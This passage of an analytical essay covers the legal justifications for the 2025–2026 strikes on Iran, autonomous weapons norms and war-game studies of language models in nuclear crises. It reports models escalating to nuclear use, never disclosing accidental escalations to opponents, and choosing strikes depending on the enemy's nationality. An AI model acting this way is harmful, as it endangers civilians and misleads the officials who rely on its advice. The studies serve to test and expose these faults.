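The court's reply is less reassuring if states keep the word "self-defence" but stretch its meaning. If enough such claims were accepted, the rule would keep its wording but prohibit much less. Changing the rule formally is harder. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, D'Alessandra (2026) explains that the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, which binds every state. Other states must not help an aggressor or recognise its gains as lawful.

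### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. Earlier that year, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium within days, but that it had not decided to build a bomb and needed at least a year to fit a warhead to a missile.

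Israel made several arguments for its attack. In a letter included in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025), foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar called Iran's nuclear and missile programmes an imminent threat, wrote that Iran planned to make 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and described the attack as the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. He also referred to an "ongoing armed conflict". The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) justified the American strikes mainly as a defence of Israel against the nuclear programme.

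Some lawyers supported Israel. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argued that Israel didn't have to show that another Iranian attack was imminent, because the two countries had been in armed conflict since at least April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany also thought that a conflict was under way, but they insisted in a June 2025 Just Security essay that Israel's latest attacks still had to be necessary and proportionate.

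Governments were divided over the strikes. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to Outlook India. At a Security Council meeting after the American bombing, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or denied its legality, and only Israel clearly supported it. Britain told the Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat, without saying whether the action was lawful.

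### The justifications of 2026

The attack of 28 February 2026 was much larger, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start. Officials gave at least three legal reasons for it over the next eight weeks.

Israel called its strike on Iran pre-emptive, and President Trump said that the Iranians "were going to attack first". The public evidence doesn't support the claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. Chatham House found no sign of an imminent attack on American forces, and wrote that Iran was five to ten years from having a missile that could reach the United States. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had himself said not long before the attack that Iran's uranium enrichment was not under way. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

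Chatham House also takes the months of joint planning as a sign that the war was preventive, but this is weaker evidence, because armies often plan attacks that they hope never to make. The timing better supports that view, because it suggests that the attackers were not responding to a warning. According to reports that Finucane cites, they attacked when they did because they had a chance to kill Khamenei.

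**Expected retaliation.** Rubio argued that the United States had to strike first because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would then hit American bases. Eliav Lieblich, a law professor, calls this "double preemption" in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). The argument requires two predictions instead of one. If Rubio was 90 per cent sure that Israel would attack, and 90 per cent sure that Iran would hit American bases if it did, he could be only 81 per cent sure that both would happen.

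Lieblich's more serious objection is that the United States had planned the attack with Israel and could have used its influence to stop it. A state can't create a danger and then cite it to justify a strike. If other states adopted Rubio's reasoning, any ally of an attacker could join the first strike because the victim might hit back. Trump contradicted Rubio within hours, and Rubio later backed away from the claim.

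On 2 March, the White House (2026) told Congress that the Iranian threat had become "untenable", without mentioning an imminent attack. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) called the operation the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". The letter still referred to imminence, but argued that it must be judged in light of Iran's conduct since 1979.

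The fullest version came on 21 April, in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum by its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". His argument runs as follows:

1. Iran and armed groups it supports attacked Americans more than 100 times between 2021 and 2024. Iran also fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. These attacks were part of armed conflicts with both countries.
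2. The ceasefire of June 2025 only paused the fighting. The parties made no agreement to end it, and all of them went on planning for more.
3. During a continuing conflict, a state doesn't have to show before each operation that an attack is imminent, or that force is again necessary and proportionate.
4. Even if it did, the scale of the Iranian threat would be enough.

In a footnote, Rubinstein goes much further, arguing that the last effective chance to defend people against a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" comes before the regime obtains the weapon. That argument would justify many preventive strikes, including one very like Israel's attack on Osirak, which the United States joined in condemning in 1981.

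### Critics and defenders

Finucane argues in *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026) that the memorandum's main weakness is that it confuses an armed conflict with an armed attack. The capture of one soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict, which triggers the rules on prisoners and civilians but doesn't settle who had the right to use force. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, but that did not make the invasion lawful.

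Finucane also disputes the facts. Trump announced an "Official END" to the June war, and in October 2025 the State Department listed it among eight wars the president had ended. Iran's missile attacks of 2024 had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials and allies. Rubinstein quotes Egan's 2016 speech to argue that a state need not keep reassessing imminence, but Egan was talking about armed groups, and about states that had lawfully resorted to force in the first place, and his statement did not cover necessity or proportionality.

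Defenders of the strikes reply that critics look at each incident too narrowly. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* cites the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argue that the right of self-defence, once triggered, lasts until Iran is no longer willing or able to continue attacking. The post also relies on the "accumulation of events" doctrine, which holds that a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack.

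Part of this dispute predates the war. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court held that arming rebels can be an unlawful use of force without being an armed attack that permits a military response. The United States has never accepted that distinction, so on its view Iran's support for armed groups could more easily justify self-defence. But Finucane points out that the memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States in the eight months between the June war and February, a gap that even a lawyer who accepts the American view has to explain.

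The defenders' case for imminence also has a timing problem. They quote Rubio's warning that in "a year or a year and a half" Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could touch its nuclear programme. This is a recognisable military worry, but a threat that is at least a year away is a reason for prevention rather than pre-emption.

The critics are in the majority. In April, more than 100 legal experts signed a letter against the war. Just Security's *The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026) lists the letter alongside a reply by Corn and others. Michael Schmitt, a prominent expert on the law of war, had been open to treating Israel's June 2025 attack as anticipatory self-defence, but saw no similar case for the new one. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), also by Shany and Cohen, explains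 that the second attack was harder to justify because the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the danger was further away.

If other states copied the continuing-conflict argument, imminence would matter much less. The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and both Koreas still plan for war. Either could claim that the war never ended, and strike without showing that an attack was coming. Rubinstein doesn't say how long a pause must last to count as peace, and the two sides have exchanged fire since the armistice, though a lawyer could argue that 73 years is long enough.

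Israel and the United States based these justifications on uranium, missiles, drones and armed groups, not on a rival's automated forces. They described the drones as part of a growing arsenal and did not claim that Iranian machines might decide to attack. Their own use of AI to choose targets affected how they fought, but they didn't offer it as a reason for fighting. The strikes are therefore evidence about whether states tolerate striking first, but not that automation has made them more tolerant.

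### How other governments reacted

| Reaction to the attack of 28 February 2026 | Who reacted this way |
|---|---|
| Supported it | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania and NATO's secretary general |
| Gave no legal verdict but shared its aims | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand |
| Gave no legal verdict and stressed that it had not taken part | Britain |
| Doubted its legality but blamed Iran or defended the aims | France and Belgium |
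| Rejected its legality or condemned it | Spain, Italy, Russia and China; the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response |

These positions come mostly from Shany and Cohen and from Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), which covers the first day. Russia's foreign ministry called the attack "a pre-planned and unprovoked act of armed aggression", according to The Republic. Several Western leaders seemed to treat the law as irrelevant. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with the norms but was "justified for global security".

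Shany and Cohen suggest that such governments may have seen the attack as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase used to describe NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had little international support. They also discuss a possible right of self-preservation for states that face an existential threat, though they say a consensus in favour of it would be "highly problematic".

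Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to their article, argues that a new customary rule has to apply to everyone. The United States and Israel had not proposed a rule they would let their enemies use, and their allies may have stayed quiet because they feared Trump or liked the likely result. This is a good reason not to read silence as consent. However, the reply appeared before Rubinstein's memorandum, which states general principles about continuing conflicts and nuclear threats. Governments that object to those principles now have a text to reject, so their silence would be stronger evidence of consent than it was in March.

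According to Finucane, Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal. In the same week as the attack on Iran, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a UN resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion, which shows that they still want the ban on force to apply, at least to Russia.

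The Security Council's resolutions are weaker evidence of how states judged the strikes. On 11 March it adopted *Resolution 2817* (2026), about Iran's missile and drone attacks on Gulf states, but the United States could veto any resolution condemning its own attack. In 1981 Israel attacked alone, and the United States voted to condemn it. The Council's emergency debate on 28 February is better evidence. According to Chatham House, apart from Russia and China, only Colombia clearly treated the attack as a breach of the ban on force.

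### Has striking first become normal?

Israel bombed Osirak in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. It attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026, both times with the United States. Such attacks have recurred, but very few states have carried them out. All four were mainly preventive, so they provide little evidence about strikes on an enemy that is about to attack.

The attackers usually claimed to be acting lawfully, but their legal justifications varied. Israel said nothing officially about the Syrian raid for more than ten years, so the raid did little to establish a legal right. In 2026 the United States changed its justification from an imminent threat to a continuing conflict. By the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a state that pleads self-defence still confirms the ban on force. But the continuing-conflict argument makes self-defence easier to plead, because a state that says it is already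 at war doesn't have to admit that it struck first.

Acceptance of preventive attacks has grown unevenly since 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, whereas several democracies openly supported a much larger attack on Iran in 2026. Their support may depend on who the target was. Iran was isolated, had just massacred its own citizens, and was fighting the world's strongest military power. A similar attack by a weaker state on a less unpopular one would be a better test of general acceptance. For now, preventive attacks by the United States and Israel on Iran have become easier to repeat, but no general rule yet allows any state that feels threatened to strike first.

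### Norms that nobody announces

Governments publicly defend their decisions to go to war, but they rarely explain how they design military equipment such as air-defence consoles. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that these designs can also change norms, meaning shared standards of appropriate conduct. They criticise other scholars for concentrating on public debate and broad principles and neglecting the standards that people develop by building, testing and using weapons.

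*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, a 2022 book, uses air defence as its main case. A missile leaves a crew seconds to react, so engineers automate detection and tracking, and then perhaps firing. Trainers teach the crew to supervise the system. If the system usually works, the navy or army treats that amount of supervision as adequate and designers use it as the starting point for the next system, so human control can shrink without anyone proposing that it should.

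Bode and Tom Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines 28 air-defence systems and several of their failures, and concludes that decades of automation have gradually reduced meaningful human control over specific uses of force. In one of these failures, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, and its air-defence crews expected a counterattack. Iranian investigators found that a crew had failed to realign its radar after moving, mistaken the airliner for a threat and fired without permission. A human decided to fire, so the case is better evidence of fear and poor procedure than of excessive automation.

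Public debate can reinforce the unstated norm. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* argues that diplomats have mostly ignored existing practice and occasionally approved of it, which validates it without examining what it involves. Much of the practice also takes place out of public view, according to a summary of Bode's research project by CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

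However, governments have also promised more human control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes these explicit commitments as a soft legal norm, meaning a shared expectation that isn't binding in itself. The two findings are compatible, because states can agree that humans must stay in control while their armed forces gradually come to treat a crew member having five seconds to press a button as sufficient control.

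There is good evidence that militaries have reduced the human role in air defence. It is harder to show that other states regard the reduced role as proper, because their silence about how a military runs its air defences is even more ambiguous than their silence about a war. Acceptance in one area also need not spread to others. Navies have long relied on the automated Phalanx gun, but nobody has publicly authorised a similar machine to bomb launchers before they fire.

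### One process or two?

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bode and Huelss (2017) claim that autonomous weapons can change ideas about both when and how force is appropriate. Their air-defence evidence is mostly about how force is used, so it bears less directly on pre-emption, which concerns when to use it.

Acceptance of pre-emptive strikes and acceptance of automation so far look like separate processes. After dramatic attacks, presidents and foreign ministers argue for striking first, and other governments respond in public. Acceptance of automation grows slowly as militaries buy automated systems and train with them, and it attracts little attention unless something goes wrong. Navies also automated missile defence without adopting pre-emptive doctrines, and the case for attacking Iran didn't depend on automation.

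They could merge if militaries used software to judge hostile intent. American rules of engagement allow a unit to fire in self-defence at a force that threatens to attack imminently, and state that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. Today a commander decides how to interpret "imminent". If software scored approaching aircraft for hostile intent and fired at any that scored above 80, whoever chose that threshold would in effect decide what imminent means. Other governments might never learn the threshold, so they could neither accept nor reject it.

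If Westland bought an automated force that could attack with one minute's warning, Eastland might also invoke the last-window test, arguing that its last safe chance to act came before Westland switched that force on. Rubio reasoned similarly when he warned about Iran's growing arsenal. Eastland would still have to convince other governments that Westland meant to attack. Sa'ar told the Security Council that Israel had "reliable intelligence" about Iran's nuclear work, but no state has yet asked the Council to accept a computer's estimate of a rival's intentions as proof that an attack was imminent.

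## What experiments and war games show about automated escalation

There is no public record of a crisis in which both sides' software could start attacks without human approval. Researchers therefore study automated systems used outside war, and games in which people or AI models play the leaders.

### The flash crash of 2010

The usual analogy for machines provoking one another is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Share prices were already falling when, at 2.32 p.m., an American investment fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. According to a report by two US regulators, the fund's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often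 to each other. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

As prices fell, other buyers withdrew. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2.45 orders to buy SPY, a fund tracking the same index, had dropped to a quarter of their morning level. The exchange's software then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's E-Mini program kept selling until 2.51. The pause did not cover individual shares, and a few briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a new rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

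Eastland and Westland could produce similar feedback with their counter-fire systems. Suppose each side fires 1.2 shells for every shell it receives. After 20 replies, one shell has grown into a salvo of about 38. This takes five minutes at fifteen seconds per reply, or ten hours if an officer needs half an hour to approve each one. The growth comes from the ratio, which human gunners might also choose, but automation leaves much less time for anyone to notice the escalation and stop it.

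The flash crash is a weaker analogy for how fighting stops. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but no authority can do that to two armies, and a general who pauses can't be sure that the enemy has paused too. Low prices also attracted buyers, who helped the market recover. In war, fear, exhaustion and ammunition shortages can slow escalation, but they may take longer to work. The flash crash is good evidence that programs following simple rules can together produce a result nobody wanted, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen between armies.

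### War games with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about a future conflict in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. The speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, as Eastland might by switching its batteries to automatic fire. The researchers worried that machines would be worse than people at recognising an enemy's attempt to de-escalate.

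This was a single exploratory game, and its autonomous weapons existed only in the rules and the players' imaginations. It shows how accidental escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

The RAND game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. *Wargame of Drones* (Erik Lin-Greenberg, 2022) offers a possible explanation. Lin-Greenberg had teams of national security professionals play through a crisis in which an enemy shot down one of their aircraft, and varied whether the aircraft had a crew. Teams that lost a drone escalated less than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. If nobody dies, leaders feel less anger and less pressure to retaliate, so the enemy has less reason to fear retaliation for shooting down a drone.

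This result fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared air strikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Drones could still make a crisis more dangerous if states lose many more of them. Suppose losing a crewed plane leads to air strikes 40 per cent of the time, and losing a drone only 10 per cent. If an enemy shoots down five drones where it would have shot down one crewed plane, the chance that at least one loss leads to air strikes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Lin-Greenberg's games measured the response to a single loss, so they don't show whether drones make a whole crisis safer. Humans flew the drones from the ground and chose how to respond, so the games are weak evidence about software that retaliates by itself.

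People can also escalate disastrously in war games without AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Studies that find AI players using nuclear weapons therefore need human players in the same game for comparison, but most have none.

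### The first language-model games

In 2024 researchers began publishing war games played by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences.

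All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some of the reasons they gave included deterrence or the advantages of striking first. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to favor the kind they rate highly.

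The averages are hard to interpret because a few rare events can dominate a model's score. A nuclear attack scored 60 points and a peace negotiation −2, so it took thirty negotiations to cancel one nuclear attack. That weighting may be reasonable given the harm involved.

*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably with details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious flaw in a simulation of human leaders.

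These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 more recent models.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In the most widely reported experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

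A turn worked as follows:

1. Each player assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once, so neither player could wait to see what the other had done.
5. Territory usually moved towards the player that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead ended the game.

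Players chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne assigned each action a number but showed the players only their descriptions.

At the nuclear levels, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance of such an accident was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No player told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted players to consider doing so. Opponents typically treated the accidents as deliberate.

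This is some of the study's best evidence about feedback, because it shows how one automated player can take another's error as a sign of hostility. But the accident rate is invented and very high. At 10 per cent per action, seven nuclear-level actions have a 52 per cent chance of producing at least one accident.

### What happened in 95 per cent of games

Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). A signal could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes this correctly, but press coverage often presented the figure as the rate of nuclear use. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time.

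Payne added to the confusion by also giving 95 per cent as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning attacks with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. He counted every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including some that are only threats to destroy cities. He writes that players made such threats three times when no player had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those threats came in three separate games where no player went on to use nuclear weapons, then players used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

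The table shows how often each model reached each level. It counts both sides when a model played itself, so each percentage is out of 14.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

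All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations in which nuclear use also usually stayed limited and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

### Deadlines and concessions

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six cases (17 per cent). In games with a deadline, it did so in all eight. If deadlines had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only about 3 times in 1,000, though the cases are not fully independent because GPT-5.2 played itself in one game. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero without a deadline to 75 per cent with one.

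Payne's games with deadlines also had higher stakes than those without. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an attempt to overthrow the player's government and a winner-take-all contest for minerals. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the higher stakes as well as to the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, but argues that each model's behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likelier cause.

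Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no player chose any of them. The most peaceful action anyone chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated on the turn after a nuclear-level action only 25 per cent of the time. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25 per cent as the figure for tactical nuclear use, but the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

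The scoring probably explains part of this. A player that conceded would usually lose territory, and territory decided who won. The rules also rewarded nuclear use directly. A threat to destroy cities counted as 850 points of escalation if either side had already used a nuclear weapon, but only 350 if neither had. Against an opponent fighting an all-out conventional war, which counted as 100, that meant a gap of 750 points instead of 250. Players couldn't see these numbers, but they could see territory change hands. The score also didn't count civilian deaths, so a player could win after a nuclear exchange that no real leader would call a victory.

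One game shows that the rules did not force players to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one side was slowly losing territory.

### The first-strike scenario

One of Payne's scenarios closely resembles Schelling's example of the armed householder and the burglar. Payne gave the players 15 turns and told them that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours. The side that struck first would probably survive, and "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction."

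The models responded differently. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, arguing that its chance to pre-empt was disappearing. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in this scenario, which an accident turned into all-out war. Claude, playing against Gemini, first returned its forces to their original positions, pointing out that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. Claude later escalated and won.

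Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 held back under the same warning in earlier rounds that had no enforced deadline. This would be his most direct evidence that the deadline itself matters, but his list of games without deadlines doesn't include this scenario, so it is unclear how much weight to give the comparison.

Gemini's attack is weak evidence that AI would misjudge a real warning. Payne's instructions put the probability of an attack close to 100 per cent and made striking first look far better than waiting, so the *a/b* rule favoured striking for any player that believed them. The doubts in Claude's output are more informative because they drew on another part of its briefing, which rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable. A better test would vary how reliable the warning was and measure whether each model became more likely to strike as reliability increased.

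### How much the instructions matter

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce escalation without retraining a model. They ran a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied the model's instructions and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and ran each version ten times.

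| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only about 8 per cent. The de-escalation instruction worked best and also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations.

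Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can greatly change a model's behaviour with 50 words, but this is not entirely reassuring, because a commander who wants aggressive options could write a different 50 words. Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable without improving its judgement, so a model that tends to attack might do so more consistently. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so it can't distinguish careful restraint from giving in to every threat.

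League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, varied the aims of AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players managed the crisis without going to war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than any aggressive tendency in the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to training data that contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

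Both explanations could be right. GPT-4-Base escalated more than other models in the same game, which suggests that training matters. Mistral-7B's behaviour changed a lot when only its instructions were changed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

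*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the researchers primed them to think about coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh language and economic pressure as escalation, along with military moves, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model was close to war.

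### The same model in different tests

Three studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about realistic crises, with no score and no winner.

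| Test | What the model stood to gain | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, usually by escalating further than the opponent | Reached tactical use or higher in 17% of cases |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a final turn | Reached tactical use or higher in 100% of cases |
| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing; the model only recommended a response | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

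The tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 simply aggressive or cautious. Touchent's result is mostly evidence that the model plays to win. His most surprising finding is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese in the version where its side was already winning and did not need to launch. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

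Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses, far more evidence than Payne's 21 games provide. Every model nearly always avoided nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats much more often, in up to 22 per cent of responses. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap could reflect bias in the models or real differences between the two countries' nuclear policies, and the study does not establish which.

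The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time, a staff officer who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The officer could then show the general only that answer.

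*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of still newer models, looked directly at pre-emption. It told models that an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians and that the only way to prevent this was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian, and in none when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. The test used one scenario, but the gap is too large to be chance. A government that bought such software for warning or planning would need to check whether how often the software chose to strike depended on who the enemy was.

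### From games to real forces

None of these studies tested anything like Phalanx, which has no language model and doesn't consider reputation or resolve. They are more relevant to decision-support systems such as Maven, which includes a version of Claude. Even there, officers can reject a recommendation, and how often they do depends partly on automation bias. A military would also give the software documents, instructions and tools that could change its answers.

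Using AI to run the simulation creates another problem. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in an open-ended war game, language models can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model acting as referee is biased toward letting nuclear threats succeed, planners may mistake that bias for a finding about war. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to shape doctrine without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now the games should be used to find faults in the models. This seems right, because a game can reveal that a model misreads accidents or changes its advice with the enemy's nationality, and developers can then look for the same fault in a real system. The percentage of games that end in nuclear war is much less useful because it depends heavily on the rules.

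To learn whether automation makes real leaders more likely to strike first, researchers would need to put officers and software in the same game. They could give teams an ambiguous warning, with or without AI advice, and either ten minutes or two hours to decide. Comparing the four groups would show whether the advice, the time pressure or the combination made pre-emption more common. The warning would have to be false in some games and true in others, so that researchers could count both the attacks that teams failed to stop and the wars they started by mistake.

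## How automation and pre-emptive planning feed suspicion between states

In simulated crises, AI players mistook each other's accidents for deliberate attacks. Governments know more about a rival than those players did, because they have watched it buy weapons, train and handle earlier crises. Whether this knowledge reassures them depends partly on the weapons involved. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell a defensive force from an offensive one.

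### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In a crisis, an advantage for attack means a first-strike advantage. In an arms race, it means that a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheap enough that each reply costs half as much as the purchase that provoked it, an initial $100 million leads to $200 million of spending in total and the race dies out. If each reply costs more than the last, the race keeps escalating.

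Combining the two conditions gives four situations. The examples from military AI are illustrations, and some could move to another cell as technology changes.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell attack from defence** | Peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors. Example: software that finds mobile launchers, for warning or for bombing | States are suspicious but have less reason to strike first. Example: short-range drones that stop tanks but can also cross a border |
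| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give warning. Example: a fleet of uncrewed landing craft | Peaceful states can feel safe together. Example: Phalanx guns on ships |

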